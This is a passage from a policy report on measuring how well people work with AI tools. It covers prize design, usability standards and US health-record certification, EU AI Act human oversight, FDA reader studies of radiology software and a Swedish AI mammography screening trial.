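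This result depended on the programs of the time, though people have often cited it as a permanent fact about humans and machines. Those programs still evaluated some kinds of position incorrectly, and a person who compared several of them and knew their weaknesses could catch the mistakes. As the programs improved, there were fewer mistakes to catch. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw. Players may still add a little by choosing which lines to investigate, but this rarely wins them a game.

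Freestyle chess had one rule worth copying, which let programs enter without a human partner. Anyone could then see from the results whether people were still contributing. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's centaur evaluations would need a similar comparison, repeated with each new generation of models.

### Whether prizes change what people invent

A prize's winners are poor evidence of its effect, because they might have invented the same thing without it. Thirty-two of the 35 dementia prize applicants who answered a survey question about earlier funding had already received money to develop technology.

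*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) provides a better test. It studies the prizes for farm technology that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered at annual competitions between 1839 and 1939. For part of that period, the society chose prize categories by strict rotation, regardless of how quickly each area of technology was advancing. Simply comparing areas with and without prizes would mislead if the society had favoured those already advancing quickly.

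The prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents at the time, and medals had a larger effect than money. The three economists also concluded that inventors switching from other work could not explain the increase, so the prizes seem to have produced additional invention.

That last finding is encouraging for anyone hoping to influence AI companies, which would hardly notice £1 million. A medal that customers recognised might be worth more to them. Victorian makers of ploughs and steam engines were much smaller firms, though, and they competed to sell to the farmers who came to the show. An AI prize would need an audience of buyers too, such as hospital managers who agree to consider the winner for their next contract.

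### Rules for an assistive AI prize

The organiser should recruit the participants, because a team that brings its own can spend four years training one exceptional participant. Cybathlon's eligibility criteria show how to define a fair pool. For a nursing prize, the pool might be hospital nurses with at least two years' experience. The organiser would assign them to products at random and give each nurse the same training, perhaps ten hours, since people's first hour with a product can be misleading.

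Some of the nurses should serve as a control group, using only their normal software. DARPA paid nobody in 2004 because no vehicle finished. An assistive prize should likewise go unpaid if no product beats the control group by a margin the organiser announced beforehand.

All groups need the same time limit, which should include time spent checking and correcting the AI's work and be long enough for people to get tired. A tool that demands constant attention would do worse over a full shift than in an eight-minute race. The organiser should keep the exact tasks secret until the day, so that nobody builds a tool that works only on those tasks.

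A trial like this is affordable for many occupations. By the usual formula, it would need about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two products, or 1,050 people for five finalists and a control group. If testing each person took two researchers two hours, as in the CrossSense study, the total would be 4,200 hours of researchers' time. At an assumed £50 an hour, the testing would cost £210,000, a small part of what was spent running the dementia prize. Recruiting that many people with early dementia would be far harder than paying for the visits, but this would not be true of office workers.

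The organiser must also decide how to treat an entry in which the person does nothing. Suppose unaided people score 60 out of 100, and three invented products compete. Users of one, Autopilot, accept whatever it produces.

| Product | Alone | With a person | Uplift | Synergy | Lead over the best machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 92 | 92 | +32 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner | 80 | 90 | +30 | +10 | −2 |
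| Notebook | 50 | 78 | +18 | +18 | −14 |

A prize for uplift would go to Autopilot, even though its users contribute nothing. Notebook would win a prize for synergy because it scores so poorly alone, even though its users do worst. The last column avoids both problems by comparing every result with the best score that any entrant's machine achieves alone, as freestyle chess did. Nobody would win here, which is the right outcome because the task no longer needs a person, and the organiser should choose a different task. If Autopilot had not entered, the best machine alone would have scored 80, and Partner would have won by 10 points. A team could still withhold a strong autonomous system to keep the baseline low, so the organiser should also run the leading public models alone on the tasks.

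This rule would be wrong for some assistive technology. Cybathlon's 2024 *Assistance Robot Race* was open to people with severe impairments of both arms and allowed manual, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2024) developed the winning system, in which the pilot uses a joystick to steer a robotic arm roughly towards an object and the AI completes the movement. Someone who cannot lift a cup gains nothing from having to do more of the work. The robot needs to do what its user wants, and a contest can test that directly. The organiser could privately tell each pilot which of three drinks to ask for and award the point only if the robot brings that one.

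## Usability standards and the certification of electronic health records

A standards body can define a measure that any buyer can put in a contract and any regulator can use in certification, whereas a prize organiser's rules apply to one contest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined such a measure for office software in 1998. The United States later included it in the certification of electronic health records, while paying hospitals and doctors to adopt them. Developers had to test their records with users and report the results, but they could be certified even if the results were bad.

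### Usability as an outcome of use

ISO 9241-11 (ISO, 1998), a standard for office work at computer screens, defines usability as how far specified users can achieve specified goals with a product, in a specified context of use, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. According to Userfocus's summary, the standard makes no specific recommendations about a product's attributes. A program with large buttons and a tidy menu is not usable under this definition if the people who need it can't finish their work.

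ISO's revised *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) divides effectiveness into accuracy and completeness. Efficiency covers the time, human effort, money and materials spent to get the result. For a nurse recording drug doses, accuracy might be the share of entries without a mistake, completeness might be the share of due doses recorded, and efficiency might be the minutes spent on each patient.

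This is an assistive metric, and it predates current AI by decades. It measures T, the score of people working with the product, but does not require testing people without the product or the product alone. T is enough to choose between two products if comparable users do the same tasks with each. It is not enough to calculate uplift or synergy.

The definition also leaves buyers to decide how much each component matters. Suppose doctors complete 90% of drug orders correctly with one product, at six minutes an order, and 80% with another, at four minutes. Dividing the percentage correct by the minutes per order gives 15% a minute for the slower product and 20% for the faster one. A hospital should still prefer the slower product if a wrong order could injure someone.

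ISO (2018) lists public and corporate purchasers among its intended users but does not prescribe a test method. A buyer therefore needs to choose one before it can ask suppliers for results.

### A common format for test reports

In October 1997 NIST began a project to make software usability more visible to customers. Over four workshops, suppliers, large corporate customers, consultants and academics wrote the Common Industry Format for usability test reports, drawing on formats their companies already used. The participants included Boeing, Oracle and Microsoft, according to NIST's *Usability Standard Achieves International Status* (2005). The format became an American standard in December 2001 and an international one, ISO/IEC 25062, a few years later.

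NIST says the format is meant to encourage buyers to consider usability when they choose software. A report in this format describes the participants, their tasks and the test conditions, then gives results such as completion rates, times, errors and satisfaction. It separates the tasks that participants finished alone from those they finished with the tester's help. That distinction would be useful in trials of AI assistants, where a researcher could easily step in to help a confused user.

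The format standardises how suppliers report a usability test but lets them choose the test. One supplier might ask experienced doctors to renew a prescription, while another asks newcomers to order a drug in gradually decreasing doses. Both could report completion rates under the same heading, and the first would probably score higher, regardless of which product was easier to use. A careful buyer could at least see from the test descriptions that the figures were not comparable.

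NIST ran pilot trials to see whether the format helped in software purchasing. Federal certification of electronic health records later required it, and the government also used it in testing voting machines.

### What the subsidy rewarded

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in 2009. From 2011, Medicare and Medicaid paid hospitals and doctors who made "meaningful use" of certified electronic records. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare or $63,750 through Medicaid. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to those who did not qualify.

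The meaningful use requirements covered what doctors did with electronic health records. One early requirement was that more than 30% of a doctor's patients on medication have at least one drug order entered electronically. An order counted whether it took thirty seconds or ten minutes to enter.

The American Hospital Association's annual survey shows how quickly hospitals responded:

| Year | Hospitals with at least a basic electronic record |
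|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% |
| 2011 | 28% |
| 2013 | 59% |
| 2015 | 84% |

Some of this adoption would have happened without the payments. In 2017, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha estimated the payments' effect by comparing eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, the annual rise in adoption went from 3.2 percentage points before the payments began to 14.2 points afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, it went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference between the two changes, about 8 points a year, is their estimate of the effect. Psychiatric hospitals have different needs and smaller budgets, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the payments clearly sped up adoption a great deal.

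None of this money depended on how well people worked with the software. The deadlines gave hospitals a reason to buy before they had properly tried the alternatives, and a hospital that has trained thousands of staff on one system can't easily switch.

### A user test without a pass mark

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the criteria for certifying electronic health records. Its first criteria, written for the start of the payments in 2011, included no usability test. ONC added one in 2012, called "safety-enhanced design", for the next generation of certified products. Many hospitals had already chosen their supplier by then, so the rule cannot explain the early surge in adoption.

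The rule covers functions in which a mistake could harm a patient, such as ordering drugs, checking for dangerous interactions and keeping the list of implanted devices. Developers must follow a user-centred design process, which involves users while the product is being designed, and run a summative test, which measures how people perform with the finished design. ONC's *Safety-enhanced design* (2024) requires a report in NIST's adaptation of the Common Industry Format that includes the test scenarios and covers effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. ONC let developers keep some older certifications for the functions themselves but still required new usability results.

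Developers chose the scenarios, recruited the participants, and paid the accredited private bodies that certified their products. Because ONC set no minimum score, a developer could report that half of its participants had failed to order a drug correctly and still receive the certificate.

Raj Ratwani, who studies the design of medical systems at the American hospital group MedStar Health, led an audit of the reports from 41 vendors of certified records, which appeared in 2015. Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* gives most of these results:

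| Finding | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| Did not state a user-centred design process | 34% |
| Tested fewer than 15 users | 63% |
| Included no doctors in tests of systems meant for doctors | 17% |
| Gave too little detail to tell whether doctors took part | 12% |

Only the first row shows a breach of the rule. Testing with fifteen users was recommended but not required, so a vendor was allowed to test with eight. Some vendors in the first row may have had a design process and failed to describe it. But stating the process was required and easy to check, and about a third of the reports passed certification without doing so.

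ONC (2015) then set a minimum of 10 participants for each function. That is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a share p of users would make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Users who would make the mistake | 10 participants | 15 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 54% | 99% |
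| 1% | 10% | 14% | 63% |

If none of the ten participants in a usability test makes a particular mistake, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hospital that enters thousands of drug orders a day needs to know about much rarer mistakes. Ten participants are also far too few to rank products.

The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, tried to make the reports more useful. With MedStar, it used them to score 20 common products on a 15-point scale for how well their developers had followed good practice in design and testing. A public rating could embarrass a developer into running better tests. But as Ratwani acknowledged at the time, it could not show which product doctors worked best with. It rated the development process rather than the usability of the product, so a developer could earn full marks by thoroughly testing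 a bad design.

Certification also had a problem with products built to pass the test. In 2017 the records company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle Justice Department allegations, without a finding of liability. One part of the certification test used 16 drug codes. According to the government, the company had typed those 16 codes into its software instead of enabling it to look up any drug in a complete database. That part tested a function, not usability, but a developer that knows the usability scenarios in advance could likewise make just those few tasks easy to do.

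### What clinicians experienced

Melnick and colleagues surveyed 870 American doctors in 2017 and 2018 about their electronic health records, using the System Usability Scale, a ten-question form applied to many kinds of products. The records scored 45.9 out of 100, compared with about 68 for a typical product. Doctors who gave lower ratings were also more likely to report burnout, although burnout may lead doctors to rate software more harshly.

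Performance data support the complaints. In 2018 Ratwani and colleagues had emergency doctors perform the same six tasks at four hospitals, two using Epic's software and two using Cerner's. Error rates in ordering a steroid at gradually decreasing doses ranged from 17% to 50% across the sites. With only 12 to 15 doctors at each site, the individual rates are imprecise. But results varied even between hospitals with the same vendor, because each hospital configures the software for itself, and a developer's laboratory test could not have captured that variation.

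Evidence on harm is harder to interpret. Howe and colleagues searched 1.7 million patient-safety reports, most of them from Pennsylvania, and found 557 (0.03%) that explicitly suggested a record's usability had contributed to possible harm. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted only reports that named a vendor or product, and a nurse who selects the wrong patient from a confusing list may blame herself rather than the software.

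Another kind of test does examine records after hospitals have installed them. In a voluntary exercise run by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation founded by large employers, hospital staff enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients and note whether the record warns them. Classen and colleagues found that the average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, when the records still missed about a third of the dangers. This is a standalone test of the installed system, because the staff only record whether a warning appears. It does not measure whether a busy doctor who has already seen many warnings would heed another.

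Insurers' demands for documentation and hospitals' own choices also contributed to bad records, so it would be wrong to blame the usability rule for them. There is also no good evidence that the rule improved them. Researchers could have tested for an effect by comparing error rates in the functions the rule covered with those in similar functions it left out, before and after developers had to comply. If error rates fell faster in the covered functions, the testing requirement would deserve some of the credit. HITECH provides strong evidence that money can spread software, but without such a comparison it provides almost none that a compulsory report can make software easier to use.

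### The usability rule in 2026

The safety-enhanced design rule was nearly removed. In December 2025 ONC proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria, and ONC's *HTI 5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) lists this one among them. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* summarises the reasons: good design practices were already widespread, few people used the reports, and the administrative costs were no longer justified.

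The second reason is the most damaging because the Common Industry Format was supposed to help buyers, and a report that buyers ignore gives a developer no reason to improve its product. Removing the report saves money, but having an independent body test every product on the same tasks would also save money, and it would make the report worth reading.

The final rule of October 2026 cut only 14 criteria. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC kept its baseline requirements for usability. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, adds that developers can now attest to their safety-enhanced design instead of running summative laboratory tests. If so, the criterion remains but no longer requires developers to test with users. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that lighter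 requirements will give developers more time to work on what hospitals and doctors need, and will bring in new competitors.

The same rule ends a disclosure requirement for AI. Since January 2025, certified records that offered predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis, had to show users 31 facts about each tool, including its training data, its known limits and how well it performed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC ended this requirement partly because clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety. They had a good point, since nobody expects clinicians to compare suppliers while treating patients. From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to require them in its contract.

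The usability rule also covered decision support, but a developer could test whether doctors managed to open and dismiss an alert and still not show that the alert improved their decisions.

Medical devices face stricter rules than electronic health records. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) describes final guidance under which some applications to the US Food and Drug Administration must include validation testing with users, depending on whether the device involves critical tasks. The agency can keep a device off the market if the evidence is inadequate. According to Nonalgorithmic, many of the decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the agency's device review.

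### Human oversight in AI standards

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

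The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not explicitly require a trial with overseers. Article 15 requires developers to declare the system's accuracy, but this can be the accuracy of the system alone. A developer might therefore provide clear instructions and a well-placed stop button without finding out whether people notice when the system is wrong.

Standards could fill this gap. Once the Commission has accepted a harmonised European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write such standards for high-risk AI. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers record-keeping and transparency. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing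 the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the standards were not ready.

International standards already exist for related matters. ISO and its partner for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish them jointly.

| Standard | Subject | Minimum score for people using the system? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI | No |
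| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Qualities of an AI system, including how well users can control it | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) | How people or other systems can take control of an automated AI system | No |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard that companies most often advertise. Its certificate covers the company's procedures, so a hospital cannot learn from it whether nurses make fewer mistakes with the company's product. ISO and IEC have also been preparing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Any test it recommended would be compulsory only if a law or contract required it.

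A standard for oversight could specify a fairly simple test. The evaluator gives overseers a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs, without saying which are which, and counts two things: the share of errors that they catch (c) and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn (f). If the system alone is wrong in a share e of cases, and the overseers always replace a caught error with the right answer, the share of errors left at the end is:

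e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The figures here are invented:

| System's errors (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 8% | 11.2% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 5.7% |

In the first row, the overseers reduce the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. In the other two they increase it, although they still catch 60% of the system's errors. The third row is more troubling for lawmakers because the overseers are no worse than in the first. The system has improved, so there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change. Oversight that increases the error rate could therefore meet a standard that sets a minimum catch rate but doesn't limit false corrections. Such a standard would also need to require a new test whenever the system changed much.

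Reversals in ordinary use are easier to count, but less informative. Medicare is testing AI in decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The review made a large difference to patients, but to find out whether it made the decisions more accurate, Medicare would need independent clinicians to judge a sample of cases, including some that the AI had approved, without knowing what the AI or the reviewers had decided.

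### Who writes the standards and how long they take

National standards bodies propose, draft and vote on ISO standards through expert committees. Companies, universities and government agencies supply the experts and usually pay for their time, which favours large developers over hospitals, small firms and trade unions. The Common Industry Format shows that customers can strongly influence a standard if they take part. Boeing bought enough software to have good reason to want honest usability reports, and Oracle and Microsoft had good reason to take its views seriously.

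An ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop. The Common Industry Format took just over four years to become an American standard, and ISO took twenty years to revise its definition of usability. Tasks chosen at the start of such a process would be useless for testing AI by the end.

The definition and the report format lasted because they contained no tasks. A standard for assistive AI could also leave out tasks and set rules for recruiting users, training them, limiting their time and reporting scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. A testing body such as NIST could then write new tasks each year and keep them secret until the test. The regulator or buyer should set the pass mark and can raise it as products improve, as the EPA did with Energy Star.

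## Testing radiologists with and without AI

A company that wants to sell tumour-finding software in the United States generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that doctors read scans better with it than without it. By contrast, developers of electronic health records could report bad results from their user tests and still get a certificate.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA sorts image-reading software by what it does for the doctor:

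| Type | What the software does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal | Doctors read better with it |
| Diagnosis | Characterises a lesion, for example with a score | Doctors read better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis | Both | Doctors read better with it |
| Triage | Alerts doctors to urgent scans without marking the problem | Urgent scans get attention sooner |

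The rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, require tests of the software alone for all four types. For the combined type, the doctors in the test must also match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a company can't inflate its uplift by testing novices and then selling to specialists.

The rules set no minimum gain and leave companies some choice of method, such as a side-by-side comparison with a product already on the market. They also don't require synergy, so a product can pass if doctors improve with it, even if they would do better by accepting its every answer. Because each company chooses the scans and doctors for its own tests, a hospital can't rank products by the gains on their labels.

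### How a reader study works

The usual test is a reader study, in which a group of doctors reads the same set of scans with and without the software. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes the design for detection software. Its recommendations are not binding, but the FDA encourages companies to submit their plans for review before starting the study.

The company first collects scans and establishes which patients had the disease, for example from biopsies. It usually enriches the set by adding diseased cases. If five in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, a study would need 20,000 women to include 100 cancers, while an enriched set needs only a few hundred scans.

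Every doctor then reads every scan twice. In a cross-over study, they first read half of the scans alone and half with the software. At least four weeks later, they read all the scans again with the two halves swapped. The gap, called a washout period, gives them time to forget the scans, and the swap cancels out the effect of an unusually good or bad session. If the software is meant only as a second look, one session can be enough. The doctor records an opinion, sees the software's marks and then revises it.

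For each scan, the doctor rates how likely disease is. The study's main score is usually the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here are one doctor's ratings out of 100 for seven invented patients:

| Patient | Without software | With software |
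|---|---|---|
| Cancer 1 | 80 | 85 |
| Cancer 2 | 55 | 65 |
| Cancer 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Healthy 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Healthy 2 | 40 | 45 |
| Healthy 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy 4 | 10 | 10 |

Three cancers and four healthy patients make 12 pairs. Without the software, the cancer has the higher rating in nine of them (4 + 3 + 2), so the AUC is 0.75. With it, Cancer 2 also gets a higher rating than Healthy 1, so the AUC rises to 10/12, or 0.83, an uplift of 0.08.

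But suppose this doctor calls back every patient rated 50 or higher. The doctor calls back the same three people with or without the software, so the software has raised the AUC without changing anyone's care. For this reason the FDA also recommends reporting sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom doctors call back, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom they don't.

Results from one doctor are weak evidence. If three colleagues read the same scans and their AUCs change by 0, +0.17 and −0.08, the average gain for the four is 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.21. That interval accounts only for differences between doctors, and the choice of scans adds more uncertainty. Real studies use enough doctors and scans to get a useful answer. In a summary reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the dental software Overjet PARL Assist raised the average AUC by 0.048,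 with an interval from 0.030 to 0.066.

This design takes little time because each doctor serves as their own control and each scan gets many readings. Fifteen doctors who each read 240 scans twice produce 7,200 readings. At an assumed two minutes per reading, that takes 240 hours, a hundredth of the time in the biology trial with novices.

The FDA also discourages companies from reusing test scans, because they might tune a product to the test. It advises a company that wants to reuse scans to draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each one appears, recruit new doctors, and let its developers see only summary results. A body that runs yearly tests of AI assistants could adopt nearly all of these safeguards.

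### Mammography software after approval

Mammography is one example of such software moving from the laboratory into clinical use. In 1998, the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, which marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to look at again. Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection and raised the payment in 2002. Radiologists used it on under 5% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2001 and on about three-quarters by 2008.

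Two large studies then compared results in ordinary clinics. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009.

| Study | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Specificity without software | Specificity with software |
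|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 2007 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman, 2015 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In Fenton's study, sensitivity rose by an amount that could easily be chance, while specificity fell by too much for chance to explain. Biopsies went up by almost 20%, and the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. Lehman found no improvement on any measure. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software.

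Neither study was randomised, so clinics that bought the software may have differed from the rest. Many radiologists in Fenton's study had also only recently started using it. Lehman's data came from later years, when users had more experience, and included 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. They missed more cancers when they used it. Comparing the same radiologists' readings removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not every difference between their patients. Lehman and colleagues concluded that insurers were paying more for no established benefit to women.

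Until 2017, Medicare paid a separate fee for each use of the software, whether or not it improved the reading. That year, nineteen years after the first approval, Medicare folded the payment into the general fee for a mammogram.

### Why early studies were more encouraging

Some early evidence was about the software's marks rather than radiologists' decisions. A well-known study from 2000 found that the software marked 77% of the visible cancers that radiologists had previously missed. With the software, radiologists would have caught those cancers only if they had believed the marks.

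Experiments with doctors also found gains. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms. Thirty-one sets came from women who had been declared healthy but developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD software, the radiologists' sensitivity on those cases rose from 32% to 42%, but they also called back 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%.

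Cancer was present in a quarter of these cases. Across all the readings, the software led to 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false alarms, or about two false alarms for each additional cancer. In a clinic where five women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes in detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 140 false alarms for each additional cancer. The ratio in practice would probably be worse, because these cases were unusually hard and radiologists find most cancers without help.

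The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of healthy cases. Roughly one mark in 20 pointed to a cancer in the experiment, but in ordinary screening it would be nearer one in 1,000. A radiologist who dismisses hundreds of false marks a week may well dismiss the rare correct one too.

The FDA acknowledges several of these problems. Doctors may read differently if they notice that a test contains many cancers, and they know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. When they read first without the software and then with it, they may try less hard the first time, which makes the software look more helpful. Enriching the test with difficult cases can further exaggerate the benefit.

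The FDA first issued its recommendations for reader studies in 2012, so they played no part in its approval of products in 1998. They still allow a laboratory study with extra diseased cases in place of a test in clinics, and later evidence from clinics is scarce. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that developers had tested only 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

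A payer could fill that gap. If Medicare had provisionally paid for mammography software and asked a random half of participating clinics to wait a year before using it, it could have learned in the early 2000s what Lehman reported in 2015.

### Triage software and the route without readers

In 2018 the FDA created the triage class by authorising software that alerts stroke teams to scans with a suspected blocked artery. Triage software may move a scan up the queue, but it may not mark where the problem is or remove any scan from the queue. Developers have to show that triage is effective. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reports that, in practice, the core study is a standalone test of the software.

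RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook on regulation, gives the example of Aidoc, an Israeli company that tested its BriefCase software on 619 chest X-rays. The software caught 94.2% of the collapsed lungs, correctly passed 90.8% of the other X-rays and sent its notifications in 13.1 seconds. The notification time does not measure how soon a doctor reads the scan.

FDA scientists and radiologists in Chicago later measured the wait itself. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans from before and after a hospital installed BriefCase to flag blood clots in the lungs. For patients with clots, the average time to a first report was:

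| | Before | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes, not significant |

Moving a scan to the front of the queue saves time only if other scans are waiting. New scans of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. A computer model of the queue predicted savings of 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times, close to what the hospital observed. The same product can therefore save a lot of time in a busy department and almost none in a quiet one, and a standalone test would not show this difference.

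The before-and-after design is a weakness, because most of the later period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers also had to discard almost a third of the scans because their recorded times were impossible. Still, a general change in the hospital would probably have affected nights and weekends too.

Triage products grew fastest, as we would expect if developers choose products partly by the cost of the evidence. McNamara and colleagues counted 104 AI products for reading medical images between January 2016 and October 2023, of which 59% were for triage and 19% for detection. Triage became the most frequently cleared type in 2019, a year after the class opened.

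More recent counts show the same pattern. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 85 further clearances following the original triage authorisation, but only 21 following the 2017 authorisation of diagnosis software for breast MRI and nine following the 2018 authorisation of software that detects wrist fractures. These figures overstate the number of different triage products, because companies often get the same software cleared again for another condition. Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries on the FDA's list but only six product names.

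There are other good explanations. Minutes matter in a stroke, so hospitals had reason to want alerts. All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were triage software, as one would expect if medical need were the reason. Once the FDA has cleared one product, other companies can get theirs cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent, which makes any popular class grow. Medicare also began paying hospitals extra for one stroke triage product in 2020.

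Breast cancer is a better test because reading a mammogram an hour sooner hardly changes the outcome. Some developers still built triage software for mammography, which suggests that the easier evidence, and not only urgency, at least partly attracted them. But others obtained clearance for breast cancer detection and diagnosis software, so reader studies did not deter everyone. Most companies can also afford the doctors' time. At an assumed $300 an hour, the 240 hours in the example above would cost $72,000. The risk that the study finds no improvement may deter companies more than this cost.

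The easier route affects what doctors see. An algorithm that recognises a haemorrhage may also be able to show where it is, but a company that wants to sell it as triage software must leave out the location.

### Attempts to change the rules in 2025 and 2026

The FDA added the rule for combined detection and diagnosis software to the federal code in June 2025. That October, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned to exempt all four types of software from review before sale, on certain conditions. Companies would have judged the risks of their own products and planned how to monitor them after sale. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposing the petition. The FDA denied it on 1 April 2026.

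Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives the reasons. Harrison.ai had argued that experience with one cleared product showed a company could be trusted with the next. The FDA replied that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies had already obtained clearance for similar software. This is strong evidence that outside review improves the tests, though the FDA was defending its own role.

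Harrison.ai also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product got worse. The FDA pointed out that a radiologist often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software is right about a mammogram. The mammography studies support the FDA on this point, because radiologists used the older software for years before large comparisons showed that it wasn't helping.

Companies can instead ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, so they don't need a new application for each planned update. Separate guidance in January 2026 loosened the rules for some software that advises doctors, but an expert quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* says that software that analyses images directly still counts as a medical device.

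Software that drafts radiology reports will be the next difficulty. In June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to an Aidoc product that drafts reports on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced in November that its own drafting software had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's work with a company but does not permit sales.

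A good test of AI-drafted reports would give radiologists the same X-rays with and without drafts, some of which omit a finding, then count the errors in the signed reports and the minutes spent on them. A change in AUC for one disease would be a poor measure because a report may cover dozens of findings. Counting the radiologist's corrections, as DARPA's editors did with translations, would also mislead, because a draft with no corrections might be perfect or might have gone unread.

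### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested newer software in a working screening programme rather than under the artificial conditions of a reader study. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with software called Transpara, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists with detection.

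*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) presented the trial's final results in January 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier counts of detected cancers and readings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
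|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
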